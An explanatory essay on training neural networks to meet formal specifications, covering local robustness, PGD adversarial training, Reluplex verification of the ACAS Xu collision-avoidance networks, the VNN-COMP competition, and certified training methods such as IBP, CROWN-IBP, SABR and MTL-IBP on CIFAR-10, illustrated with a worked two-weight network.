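# Training neural networks to satisfy formal specifications: the separate lines of work and what would unify them

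## What it means for a neural network to meet a specification

A neural network is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called weights. It takes a list of numbers, such as the brightness of every pixel in a photograph or the readings of an aircraft's sensors, and returns another list, such as a score for each possible label or manoeuvre. Engineers collect examples of inputs with the right outputs, and a training procedure adjusts the weights step by step until the network's outputs are close to the right ones. A formal specification is a mathematical or logical statement of what the network must do on every input in a given set, including inputs that nobody has collected as examples.

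Specification means writing a requirement down precisely, verification means determining whether a network with fixed weights meets it, and training means setting those weights. Verification usually comes after training because, as *A Foundation for Differentiable Logics using Dependent Type Theory* (2026) explains, ordinary training uses only data and ignores the property to be proved later. In specification-driven training, also called property-driven, property-guided or constraint-based training, the requirement exists beforehand and helps to set the weights. Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues (2026) describe the resulting cycle in *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification*. One states a requirement, tries to verify the network against it and, if that fails, retrains on the same formula and tries again.

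In *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) described training and verification in practice as two parallel pipelines, each with its own version of the property and its own implementation of the network. They noted that researchers have found the two versions of the property to disagree even for simple requirements.

### Writing the requirement down

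Some requirements are too difficult to formalize. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, points out that it would be hard to define mathematically when a picture shows a dog, and that anyone who could do so would probably not need a neural network. Narrower requirements are easier to formalize, such as that a slight change to a picture should not change its label, or that two loan applicants who differ only in gender should get the same answer. Seshia, Desai and colleagues, in *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks*, add that if two applicants differ only in income, a bank that accepts the poorer one should also accept the richer one.

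Most of the requirements that researchers verify share one shape:

for all x, P(x) implies Q(f(x)).

Here f is the network. P, the precondition, picks out the inputs that matter, and Q, the postcondition, says what must be true of the output. Where P is false the specification demands nothing. An input for which P(x) holds and Q(f(x)) fails is a counterexample, and a single one is enough to show that the network violates the specification. Usually P is a box, meaning a lower and an upper limit for each number in the input, and Q is a linear inequality on the outputs or several of them joined by "and" and "or". (The loan examples compare two inputs at once, so they need a slightly larger formula with two copies of x.)

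Researchers have studied one instance of this form, local robustness, more than any other. Take one input x̂, say a photograph of a stop sign, and two small numbers ε and δ. The network is robust around x̂ if

for all x, ‖x − x̂‖ ≤ ε implies ‖f(x) − f(x̂)‖ ≤ δ,

where the double bars measure distance. The left half is P and the right half is Q. The usual measure of distance between images is the largest change in any single pixel, which makes P a box again: every pixel may move up or down by at most ε. For classifiers, researchers often replace the right half with the demand that the correct label keep the highest score throughout the box. The word "local" matters, because the statement covers only the neighbourhood of x̂. A hundred test images give a hundred separate specifications, and a published figure for "verified robustness" typically counts how many of them hold. Part of the appeal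 is how little anyone has to say about meaning. Nobody defines a stop sign; one only has to trust that pictures this close to a stop sign are still pictures of a stop sign.

### Why a good fit to the data is not enough

Ordinary training looks for the weights θ that make the average error over m examples as small as possible:

minimise over θ: (1/m) · Σ loss(f_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ).

A specification differs from an average loss over m training examples in two ways. First, it covers every input in a region, which contains infinitely many points that are not among the examples. Adding examples narrows the gaps between them but can't cover every point. Second, a specification must hold without exception, whereas an average loss can stay low even when the network is badly wrong on one input.

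A network with two weights is enough to see this happen. Let

f(x) = w·ReLU(x) − a·ReLU(x − 0.5),

where ReLU(z) is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, is the most common building block in the networks that verifiers handle. The input x ranges over [0, 1]. The training data follow y = x at the four points x = 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. The specification is a ceiling: f(x) ≤ 0.8 for all x in [0, 1].

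The weights (w, a) = (1, 0) give f(x) = x, which fits all four examples exactly. The outputs at those examples are also below the ceiling, with a maximum of 0.75. But the network violates the specification for every x above 0.8, and at x = 1 it outputs 1. Neither the training error nor a check of the specification at the data points reveals this.

The only perfect fit is (1, 0), since the example at 0.25 forces w = 1 and the one at 0.75 then forces a = 0, so a better optimiser would not help. The data do not contain the ceiling, and enforcing it reduces accuracy. The graph of f on [0, 1] consists of two straight pieces that meet at x = 0.5, so its highest point lies at x = 0, 0.5 or 1, where f takes the values 0, 0.5w and w − 0.5a. The specification therefore holds exactly when w ≤ 1.6 and w − 0.5a ≤ 0.8. Of the weights that meet it, w = 16/15 and a = 8/15 have the smallest squared error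 on the data. They give f(1) = 0.8, and their largest error on an example is about 0.083, at x = 0.75.

Real networks show the same gap on a larger scale. In *A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning*, Flinkow, Casadio and colleagues (2025) trained an ordinary image classifier on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and tested it for local robustness with ε = 0.3 (on pixel values from 0 to 1) and δ = 0.05. It labelled 99.30% of the test digits correctly. When they drew one random point from the box around each digit, the robustness condition held for 85.64% of the points. When they instead searched each box for a point that would break the condition, it held for 0.49% of the points the search produced. The box is large, so some failures were to be expected, but random testing alone would have suggested that the network mostly complied. They found the same pattern in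 a controller for a small gliding drone, which was supposed to pitch the drone down whenever it was far above its intended path. Without specification-driven training, the controller did so on 96.88% of random inputs and 34.38% of the inputs the search produced.

### What a verifier proves

*Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2017) describes conventional formal verification as follows. A tool takes a model of the system, a model of its environment and a property, and answers yes or no to whether the system satisfies the property in that environment, typically with a counterexample if the answer is no. When a network is verified on its own, the precondition P largely replaces the environment model, and tools often answer "unknown" instead of yes or no.

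A verifier is sound if it never declares that a specification holds when the network violates it. It is complete if, given enough time, it always settles whether the specification holds. Neither quality implies the other. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) calls a verifier complete when it confirms every true property, and gives the example of a program that searches for counterexamples and answers "true" whenever it finds none. This program is complete in the paper's sense, since a true property has no counterexamples. It is not sound, because it can miss a counterexample and answer "true" for a false property.

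The opposite combination, sound but incomplete, is far more useful. Such verifiers compute a range guaranteed to contain every output the network can produce on the box. If the whole range satisfies Q, so does the network. If the range is too wide to satisfy Q, the verifier has no answer, even though the network itself may satisfy Q. *FAME* (2026) calls this a "don't know" state.

Counterexamples are easier to trust than proofs, because anyone can run the network on the input and look at the output. The annual competition for verification tools relies on this. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) sets out the rules. Each task consists of a network, a precondition and postcondition, and a time limit. A correct answer earns 10 points, a wrong one loses 150, and "unknown" scores zero. When tools disagree, the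 organisers accept a claim of violation only if it comes with an input they can check.

If no tool finds a counterexample, a false claim of proof can go unnoticed. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) describes a case from the 2023 competition in which the verifier Marabou reported 100% success on one set of tasks, but the result was later found to be unsound because of a problem with an external solver. To catch such errors, Zhou, Shen and colleagues trained 26 networks to contain 206 counterexamples that the usual searches would miss. These counterexamples exposed bugs in three leading verifiers, including Marabou. Szász and colleagues point out that verifiers reason about exact real numbers, while computers round, and the result of a long sum can depend on the order of the additions. They built networks that behave correctly in exact arithmetic but misbehave on particular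 hardware or software, and every verifier they tested missed the difference.

With those cautions, we call satisfaction empirical when testing or a deliberate search found no violation, and verified when a sound verifier proved that there is none.

### Why exact answers are expensive

In exact verification of ReLU networks, deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) notes that deciding whether every input complies is coNP-complete. No known algorithm solves every instance of either problem in time polynomial in its size, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

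The difficulty comes from the ReLU units, each of which either passes its input through or outputs zero. Once it is fixed which units are on and off, the whole network reduces to linear equations, and standard linear programming can quickly decide whether a counterexample with that pattern exists. But n units allow up to 2ⁿ patterns. Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, used these on-off patterns to repair a flawed earlier proof by Katz and colleagues, and showed that the problem stays hard for networks with just one layer of ReLUs. Bournez, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks*, proved NP-completeness even for networks with a single input in [0, 1] and only four units per layer, provided there are enough layers.

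The two-weight network has the same input range but is small enough to check easily. On [0, 1] its ReLU(x) term always equals x, so only the other unit switches, and checking three points is enough to decide whether the network meets the specification. For a network with thousands of units, a complete verifier may need hours to check one specification, and it may not finish. Training has to assess the specification repeatedly as the weights change, so it needs a faster method.

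### Training on the worst input a search can find

The most widely used substitute comes from work on robustness. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, replaced the average error with an average of worst cases:

minimise over θ: the average over examples (x, y) of [ max over δ in S of loss(f_θ(x + δ), y) ].

S is the set of allowed changes to an input, such as shifts of at most ε in each pixel. The inner maximisation looks for the change that hurts most, and the outer minimisation adjusts the weights to reduce that harm. Flinkow and colleagues generalised the recipe in 2025: the search ranges over the box that P describes, and the loss measures how badly the output violates Q. (A differentiable logic is a set of rules for turning Q into such a measure.)

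Solving the inner problem exactly would be as hard as verification, so adversarial training settles for a search, normally projected gradient descent (PGD). Starting somewhere in the allowed region, PGD repeats the update

x ← Π( x + α · sign(∇ₓ loss) ).

The gradient ∇ₓ loss shows, for each number in the input, whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss. PGD moves each number by a fixed step α in that direction, and the projection Π returns the result to the region if it has left.

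In the two-weight network with (w, a) = (1, 0), the penalty is the amount by which f(x) exceeds the ceiling of 0.8, and PGD searches for a violation by increasing f. Starting from x = 0.6 with steps of 0.2, it moves to 0.8 and then to 1, where it stops with an excess of 0.2. Since f(1) = w − 0.5a, decreasing w and increasing a lowers f(1). A training step of size 0.1 changes the weights to (0.9, 0.05) and brings it down to 0.875. In later steps, fitting the data moves the weights back towards (1, 0), while the penalty moves them away. If the penalty's coefficient is too small, training converges with f still above 0.8 at some inputs.

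The search can also miss a violation. With the weights (−1, −4), which fit the data very badly but make a clear example, the output falls from 0 at x = 0 to −0.5 at x = 0.5, then climbs to 1 at x = 1. PGD started at x = 0.3 follows the slope to x = 0, where the output is 0, and finds no violation, although the network exceeds the ceiling for every x above about 0.93. In general, PGD returns the worst input it reached, so its estimate of the worst case can be too low but never too high.

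A few random restarts solve the problem with one input and two straight pieces, but images have hundreds or thousands of inputs. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD 100,000 times on individual images and found many different local maxima with very similar loss values. They took this as a sign that other gradient-based attacks would do little better, but acknowledged that isolated inputs with much higher loss might exist. The planted counterexamples of Zhou and colleagues show that such inputs can exist, at least in networks built to contain them. It is harder to say how common they are in ordinary networks, but adversarial training by itself gives only empirical satisfaction either way. The alternative is to train on an upper bound on the worst-case loss, computed by a sound verifier, though the bound may be so loose that training struggles to reduce it.

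The following cases take up these choices one at a time. ACAS Xu, a family of networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, raises the question of what verification can achieve when the specification enters only after training. Image classifiers trained on a verifier's bounds are a test of whether such training makes proofs easier to obtain, and how much accuracy is lost. Differentiable logics extend training beyond robustness, but a low loss may not mean that the formula holds. Other methods build a requirement into the network's structure or repair a network that violates it, and the question is how much a guarantee by construction can cover. Controllers act on physical systems and so influence their own next inputs, which means that stability or safety must be proved over time. Reinforcement learning from temporal logic concerns how an agent can learn from requirements about the order of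 events. Some learning algorithms guarantee only a limit on the chance of violation, and it is unclear how much that guarantee is worth. For language models, the question is which rules for behaviour a machine can check at all. Vehicle, a specification language, is an attempt to use one text for training, verification and the proof of a larger system. Together, these cases let us judge how separate the lines of work are and what a single account would have to reconcile.

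## ACAS Xu: a network specified and verified after it was trained

ACAS X is a system under development to prevent mid-air collisions, and ACAS Xu is its version for unmanned aircraft. Its designers calculated in advance the best manoeuvre for a very large number of encounters and stored the answers in a lookup table. The table takes up more than 2 GB, which is a concern for certified avionics hardware, so engineers trained neural networks to reproduce it. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) describes the result as an array of 45 networks that together need less than 3 MB.

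Each network takes five inputs: the distance ρ to the other aircraft (the "intruder"), the angle θ to the intruder measured from the aircraft's own heading, the intruder's relative heading ψ, and the speeds of the two aircraft. It returns a score for each of five possible advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. The advisory with the lowest score is chosen. A weak turn changes the heading by 1.5 degrees per second and a strong turn by 3. The previous advisory (five options) and the time until the aircraft are no longer separated vertically (nine values, from 0 to 100 seconds) determine which of the 45 networks runs. Every network has 300 ReLUs in six layers.

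### What the engineers asked for

Training only had to make the networks agree with the table. Katz and colleagues then checked ten properties of the finished networks, which they called φ1 to φ10. The third requires the network to notice an intruder that is straight ahead and approaching:

if 1500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, v_own ≥ 980 and v_int ≥ 960, then "clear of conflict" does not have the lowest score.

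Distances are in feet, speeds in feet per second and angles in radians. A relative heading of π, about 3.14, means that the aircraft are flying in exactly opposite directions. The property again has the form "P implies Q", where P is a box in five dimensions and Q holds if at least one of the other four scores is lower than the score for "clear of conflict". The property applies to 42 of the 45 networks, all except the three that are used when the previous advisory was "clear of conflict" and the aircraft are at least 60 seconds from losing vertical separation.

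### Splitting on the ReLUs

To check a property, Reluplex searches for a counterexample. Trying every on-off pattern of 300 ReLUs would mean solving up to 2³⁰⁰ linear problems. Reluplex avoids most of them by delaying the choice of whether each unit is on or off. It stores separate input and output values for each ReLU and temporarily allows them to be inconsistent. The simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programming, adjusts the values until the linear constraints hold, and Reluplex then corrects the ReLUs whose two values do not match. After correcting the same unit five times, it splits the problem into two branches, one with the unit on and one with it off. The unit is linear in both. If every branch ends in a contradiction, there is no counterexample and the property holds.

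Verifying the two-weight network f(x) = w·ReLU(x) − a·ReLU(x − 0.5) requires a single split, on whether the second unit is on or off. With weights (w, a) = (1, 0.5), the solver looks for an x in [0, 1] where f(x) > 0.8. If the unit is off, x is at most 0.5 and f(x) = x, which peaks at 0.5. If it is on, f(x) = 0.5x + 0.25, which peaks at 0.75. Neither branch exceeds 0.8, so f(x) ≤ 0.8 for every x in [0, 1]. With weights (1, 0), the "off" branch is unchanged, but f(x) = x reaches 1 in the "on" branch, and the solver can return x = 1 as a counterexample.

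On the real networks, Katz and colleagues found that Reluplex often had to split on only about 10% of the ReLUs to settle all the rest. Once it has fixed one unit, it can tighten the limits on the values of others, and some of those then have only one possible state. Katz and colleagues also gave eight very simple queries to general-purpose solvers, with four hours for each. Gurobi, the best of these solvers, answered three. Reluplex answered all eight, taking at most 93 seconds on each.

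The ten properties were much harder. They made 171 combinations of network and property, of which Reluplex proved 130, refuted 36 and ran out of time on 5. The 41 proofs of φ1, which limits the score for "clear of conflict" when the intruder is distant and slow, took 110 hours in total, or well over two hours each. (The implementation used ordinary floating-point arithmetic with checks on the rounding error, so even these proofs lack a full guarantee of soundness.)

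Of the 36 refutations, 35 concern one property, φ2, which says that "clear of conflict" should never be the worst-scoring advisory when the intruder is distant and much slower. Katz and colleagues later judged these violations acceptable. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory, so after a turn they may well prefer another turn, even when the intruder is far away. The engineers had specified something they did not need. Only the counterexample to φ8 exposed a real mistake. The network disagreed with the lookup table, as simulations had also shown, and the proposed remedy was to retrain it.

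### A shared format and a competition

Many other groups then built verifiers and tried them on the same networks. To compare tools, they adopted a common text format for queries, VNN-LIB. Each query accompanies a network stored in ONNX, a widely used file format for trained models, and describes a counterexample to the property. For the two-weight network, the query would state that the input lies between 0 and 1 and that the output is at least 0.8. If a verifier shows that no input fits this description, the property holds.

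The first version of VNN-LIB was simple, and *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) lists what it lacked. It had no formal grammar, so solvers accepted slightly different dialects. It had no number types, so a user could not state whether the solver should use real numbers or 32-bit ones. It had no formal semantics, meaning no exact rule for turning a query into a mathematical problem, so nobody could prove a verifier correct. It also allowed only one network, with one input and one output, which ruled out direct comparison between two runs.

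People worked around these limits by changing the networks. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reproduces several descriptions of such changes. The proposers of one benchmark, on a controller for taxiing aircraft, needed a condition that related output to input, so they added a connection that copied the input into the output. A team working on power grids needed sines and cosines in the condition and built them into the network. In another benchmark, a single larger network, trained for the purpose, replaced a tree of small networks that tools could not handle. These fixes are reasonable, but the verifier then examines a different network from the one an engineer would deploy.

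Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB, released in 2026, allows several networks in one query, several runs of the same network, and explicit number types. Roy and colleagues also gave it a formal semantics and checked the whole standard in the proof assistant Agda. ONNX still has no formal semantics, so they list what any network format must supply and define VNN-LIB relative to that list.

VNN-COMP, the annual competition, has used these formats since 2021. It still includes ACAS Xu, now with 186 tasks because the organisers check φ1 to φ4 on all 45 networks. Each task has a limit of 116 seconds, whereas Reluplex sometimes needed days. The leading tools still split on ReLUs, but they have replaced the simplex method with fast bounds on the network's outputs, which graphics processors can compute for many branches at once. On networks with few inputs, such as these, some tools split the input box instead.

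α,β-CROWN won in both 2025 and 2026. In 2026 it settled 3,164 of the 3,373 tasks in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples, as Ladner and colleagues report. The runner-up, vibecheck, settled 3,108. Two researchers at Stony Brook University made it in two months using Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding tool. A deliberately basic entry, which searches for a counterexample by gradient descent and then tries two methods of bounding the outputs, the second tighter than the first, without any splitting, settled 1,551. So nearly half of the main track no longer tells strong verifiers from weak ones. The 2026 competition also added two sets of ACAS Xu tasks that exist only in the new format, one on monotonicity and one on isomorphic networks, but too few participants voted for them to put them in the main track.

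### Passing every check and still colliding

A verified property of an ACAS Xu network concerns a single run of the network. But an encounter in the air lasts a minute or more, and the networks run once per second. Each advisory changes the aircraft's course, which changes the next input.

φ3 shows how little a single run can settle. Two aircraft that satisfy its precondition are closing at about 1,940 feet per second or more, so an intruder 1,800 feet away arrives in less than a second. In that time a strong turn moves the aircraft sideways by about 20 feet. The usual definition of a near-collision is less than 500 feet of horizontal distance with no vertical separation. If the aircraft are at the same altitude, a network can satisfy φ3 perfectly and the near-collision will happen anyway. The property is still worth checking, since a network that reports no conflict at that moment has clearly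 learned something wrong. It just isn't a proof of safe flight.

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, examined whole encounters. They assumed perfect sensors, instant obedience to every advisory, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed, all of which favoured the system. They rounded the state of the encounter to a grid, so that only finitely many network inputs were possible, and worked backwards from every near-collision to see whether it could have started with the intruder out of range. They found such paths within a minute, and when they replayed them on the original networks without rounding, the aircraft still came too close.

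In one of these encounters, the aircraft was slow and could not get clear in time, even though it began to turn as soon as the intruder came within range. Extending the range might fix that. In another, a faster intruder was coming from behind, and the system ordered a turn that took the aircraft back into the intruder's path when it was already moving away. In a third encounter, lasting 159 seconds, the advisory switched from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the near-collision, just as the angle θ jumped from −π to π. Both values describe the same position, directly behind the aircraft, but they are at opposite ends of the network's input range. Bak and Tran considered this jump a strong candidate for the root cause. No property of a single run of the network can rule out this problem, because it depends on the combination of two successive advisories.

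Random testing would have found few of these cases. Bak and Tran saw about 17 near-collisions per 1.5 million simulated encounters when the aircraft were at the same altitude, and about 0.07 when the vertical gap was closing. They also proved that the version of the system with rounded inputs is safe under their assumptions if the aircraft flies at between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second. The proof took 32 minutes. It does not apply to the original networks, although an engineer could choose to deploy the rounding too. At 964 feet per second, the original system failed again. These networks are an early prototype, so a finished ACAS Xu might not behave this way. Still, the findings show that properties of the networks alone were the wrong evidence for the safety of the whole system, and the same problem arises wherever a network is one part of a larger system.

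### Where specifications come from

Few systems are easier to specify than ACAS Xu. Its inputs are physical quantities with known ranges, the engineers know what a sensible advisory looks like, and the lookup table gives a right answer to compare with. Even so, φ2 was too strict, and φ3 guarantees little.

Some researchers have tried to automate the writing of specifications. *AutoSpec* (2024) generates them for networks inside larger computer systems and proposes measures of their accuracy and coverage. SpecTRA, a tool from the same year, starts from the conventional algorithm that a network replaces, such as a rule for choosing the quality of a video stream, and groups similar observations of the algorithm's behaviour into specifications. For ACAS Xu, the lookup table could serve as that algorithm. But a specification derived from an older algorithm reproduces its mistakes, and if the network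 was meant to improve on the algorithm, some violations of the specification will be improvements.

Neither approach helps much with a requirement such as "brake at a stop sign", because a stop sign is hard to define in terms of pixels. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Xie, Kersting and Neider, 2022) proposed using a second network inside the specification. The requirement then becomes that the driving network must brake whenever a separately trained detector reports a stop sign.

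The competition contains two benchmarks that take a similar approach. In one, a generative network produces sheared versions of a handwritten digit, and the verifier must show that a classifier labels all of them correctly. In the other, a generator draws a road scene with a vehicle at a requested distance, a second network estimates the distance from the picture, and that estimate must agree with the requested distance. The road-scene generator has five inputs, so the verifier searches over five values instead of thousands of pixels. But such a proof is limited by the network in the specification. If the generator never draws a vehicle in fog, the proof doesn't cover fog, and if a specification uses a stop-sign detector that misses a sign, the driving network may ignore that sign without violating the specification.

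All the ACAS Xu results described so far are about networks whose weights are already fixed. When a check fails, an engineer can repair the finished network or train again with the property included. *ART* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) takes the second approach. It computes bounds on the network's outputs over each part of the input region, trains on those bounds as well as on the data, and divides the region further where the bounds are too loose to prove the property. This produced ACAS Xu networks that provably satisfied safety properties, without losing much accuracy. Dividing the region is practical with five inputs, but an image has thousands, so training on bounds for images has to use much coarser ones.

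## Image classifiers trained on a verifier's bounds

CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, such as airplanes and frogs. Each photograph is 32 by 32 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, so a classifier receives 3,072 numbers. Cutting the range of every input in half would give 2³⁰⁷² boxes, too many to bound separately. Training on a verifier's bounds, known as certified training, therefore has to bound the whole box at once, and quickly enough to repeat at every training step.

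The specification is again local robustness. Most experiments use ε = 2/255 or ε = 8/255, so each colour value may change by up to 2 or 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. Researchers report natural accuracy, the share of unaltered test images that the network labels correctly, and certified accuracy, the share for which a verifier also proves that no allowed change alters the label.

### From a box of images to a loss

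The usual bounding method is interval bound propagation (IBP), which keeps a lower limit l and an upper limit u for every value in the network. An affine layer computes y = Wx + b. Let W⁺ be the matrix W with its negative entries set to zero, and W⁻ the matrix with its positive entries set to zero. The limits on y, in the form that *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* (2026) gives, are

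lower(y) = W⁺l + W⁻u + b,

upper(y) = W⁺u + W⁻l + b.

A ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so if the input lies between l and u, the output lies between ReLU(l) and ReLU(u). Bounding a whole network this way takes about as much computation as running it twice.

The last layer produces a score for each class, called a logit. Let t be the correct class and j any other. For every image in the box,

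z_j − z_t ≤ upper(z_j) − lower(z_t).

If the right-hand side is negative for every j, no image in the box changes the label. But the two limits may come from different images. Suppose both scores depend on one hidden value h between 0 and 1, with z_t = h + 0.5 and z_j = h. Then lower(z_t) is 0.5 and upper(z_j) is 1, so the upper bound on z_j − z_t is 0.5, which proves nothing, although the true difference is always −0.5. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) avoids this loss of precision by merging the subtraction into the last layer before computing that layer's limits.

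They then built a training loss from the limits. Let ẑ be the most pessimistic set of scores, with the correct class at its lower limit and every other class at its upper limit. The loss is

L = κ · ℓ(z, t) + (1 − κ) · ℓ(ẑ, t),

where ℓ is cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers. Cross-entropy grows when the correct score falls or another score rises, so ℓ(ẑ, t) is at least as large as the loss on any image in the box. Adversarial training approaches the worst case from below, and this loss approaches it from above. Training starts with κ = 1 and ε = 0, which is ordinary training, and then gradually lowers κ to 1/2 and widens the box. Gowal and colleagues found the slow widening necessary.

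### The two-weight network under IBP

In f(x) = w·ReLU(x) − a·ReLU(x − 0.5), with x between 0 and 1, the first ReLU ranges over [0, 1] and the second over [0, 0.5]. If w and a are nonnegative, the IBP upper bound on f is w·1 − a·0 = w. The bound doesn't depend on a because it combines the first term at x = 1 with the second term at x = 0.5 or below. With w = 1 and a = 0.5, the true maximum is 0.75, which satisfies the ceiling of 0.8, but IBP cannot certify this because its bound is 1.

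Splitting the input range into three smaller boxes makes the bounds tight enough to prove the specification. The upper limit is 0.8 on [0, 0.8], 0.9 − 0.5 · 0.3 = 0.75 on [0.8, 0.9], and 1 − 0.5 · 0.4 = 0.8 on [0.9, 1].

Training on the unsplit bound has to lower w to 0.8 instead. The best fit that passes is then (0.8, 0), with a total squared error of 0.035 on the four examples. The error is 0.0156 at (1, 0.5) and 0.0083 at (16/15, 8/15), the best weights that really satisfy the ceiling. At (0.8, 0) the second ReLU no longer contributes anything, so training has made the IBP bound exact by simplifying the network.

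Gowal and colleagues observed the same effect in large classifiers. IBP bounds are usually very loose on an ordinary network, but they become tight on a network trained to reduce them. Training this way raised the best certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255 from about 22% to 32%. *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (2019) reports, from correspondence with Gowal's team, that the CIFAR-10 result depended on an extra adversarial loss, and that certified accuracy without it was about 27%. Later methods deliberately combined IBP and adversarial losses.

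### Why tighter bounds can train worse

A tighter bound ought to cost less accuracy, and on the two-weight network it does. Since ReLU(z) is never less than z, for a ≥ 0 we have

f(x) ≤ wx − a(x − 0.5).

With weights (1, 0.5), the right-hand side peaks at 0.75, the true maximum, and no splitting is necessary. With weights (16/15, 8/15), it peaks at exactly 0.8. Training on this bound could therefore reach the best weights that satisfy the specification.

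The CROWN verifier uses straight-line bounds of this kind. *Towards Stable and Efficient Training* introduced CROWN-IBP, which computes IBP bounds inside the network and CROWN bounds for the final scores, and can shift towards pure IBP as training proceeds. It beat the IBP baselines of its time on both natural and certified accuracy. But in *CTBENCH*, a later comparison of certified training methods, Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024) found that at radius 8/255 a well-tuned CROWN-IBP certified 32.59% of the test images and plain IBP 35.28%. They note that more precise bounds often lead to worse training results, and that plain boxes remain the most effective choice.

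The usual explanation is that tighter bounds are harder to optimize with gradient descent. Both 0 and z are valid straight-line lower limits on ReLU(z), so a verifier has to choose between them. Suppose it picks z when the range of z extends further above zero than below, and 0 otherwise. If training could also adjust the threshold of 0.5 in the second ReLU, the bound for (1, 0.5) would jump from 0.75 to 1 as the threshold rose past 0.5. Gradient descent relies on small changes in the weights having small effects, and a jump like this gives it no useful slope. IBP makes no such choices, so its limits change continuously with the weights.

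### Losses that are no longer bounds

SABR, a newer method, keeps the boxes but applies them less strictly. It first runs PGD to find a bad input, then computes IBP bounds only on a small box containing that input, with radius λε for some λ below 1. In the two-weight network, the full box has radius 0.5. With weights (1, 0.5) and λ = 0.1, PGD ends at x = 1 and the small box is [0.9, 1]. The IBP bound on that box is 0.8, which satisfies the ceiling, so the loss does not push w down.

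MTL-IBP computes both the loss at the PGD input and the IBP loss on the full box, and adds them with weights:

L = (1 − α) · L_PGD + α · L_IBP.

If the loss is the amount by which the output exceeds 0.8, then at (1, 0.5) the PGD part is 0 and the IBP part is 0.2. The total is 0.2α, so a small α gives a small gradient with respect to w. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) describes SABR and MTL-IBP as "expressive" losses, in which a single setting moves the loss continuously from the adversarial value up to the IBP bound.

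Between those ends, either loss can be smaller than the worst-case loss. With weights (−1, −4), for example, PGD started at x = 0.3 moves to x = 0. SABR then computes bounds only over the box [0, 0.1], where no output exceeds 0, so its loss is zero even though f(1) = 1 violates the ceiling. Because a low training loss doesn't prove that the classifier meets its specification, a complete verifier has to check the trained classifier on each image, often with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image.

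Certified training makes these checks feasible partly because it leaves fewer ReLUs that switch on or off within the box, which are the ones a verifier must split on. On MNIST with ε = 0.1, Mao and colleagues found about a third as many in an IBP-trained network as in one trained with EDAC, a strong adversarial method. For adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifiers, the verifier did not finish a proof for any of the first ten test images. De Palma tested a similar classifier on 500 images at radius 2/255 and certified 1.2% of them, although a strong set of attacks failed on 73% of the full test set. Many of the uncertified images may well be robust, but the verifier ran out of time before it could prove it.

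### How much of the progress was tuning

Each new method was published with better results than the one before, but their developers had used different training schedules, verifiers and amounts of tuning. Mao and colleagues implemented the methods in one code base, used the same seven-layer network and verifier for all of them, and tuned each one systematically. They also fixed faults in how earlier code handled batch normalisation, a standard step that rescales values inside the network. Almost every method then achieved higher certified accuracy than originally published.

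Under equal conditions, the newer methods lost most of their reported lead over plain IBP at the larger radius, 8/255. MTL-IBP's lead in certified accuracy fell from 0.47 percentage points in the original publications to 0.13. At 2/255, MTL-IBP was still well ahead, with 64.41% compared with 55.99% for IBP.

Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) argued in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* that even a fair comparison of single configurations can mislead. Every method has settings that trade natural accuracy for certified accuracy, so a method can look weak on one because someone tuned it for the other. They instead compared each method's Pareto front, the set of configurations that no other configuration beats on one measure without losing on the other. For each method they ran three automated searches of 100 trials, scored the trials with fast incomplete verifiers,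 then checked the promising ones with α,β-CROWN.

The table gives natural accuracy, then certified accuracy, on CIFAR-10 in per cent. The figures from Kaulen and colleagues are for the configurations they compared with those of Mao and colleagues.

| Method | 2/255, Mao and colleagues | 2/255, Kaulen and colleagues | 8/255, Mao and colleagues | 8/255, Kaulen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
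| IBP | 67.49 / 55.99 | 69.18 / 55.99 | 48.51 / 35.28 | 50.98 / 35.35 |
| CROWN-IBP | 67.60 / 57.11 | 76.33 / 60.94 | 48.25 / 32.59 | 52.47 / 34.41 |
| SABR | 77.86 / 63.61 | 80.15 / 64.44 | 52.71 / 35.34 | 56.06 / 34.26 |
| MTL-IBP | 78.82 / 64.41 | 79.87 / 64.54 | 54.28 / 35.41 | 54.18 / 35.27 |

Better settings alone raised CROWN-IBP's natural accuracy by almost nine points and its certified accuracy by four at 2/255. At that radius, only SABR and MTL-IBP reach the combined Pareto front of all methods, SABR where natural accuracy matters more and MTL-IBP where certified accuracy does. At 8/255, all four methods contribute to the front, including IBP from 2018, and Kaulen and colleagues conclude that progress at this radius has stalled. Their figures, like earlier ones, are probably too high in absolute terms because they followed the field's habit of choosing settings on the test images.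 The results were worse when they chose settings on separate images.

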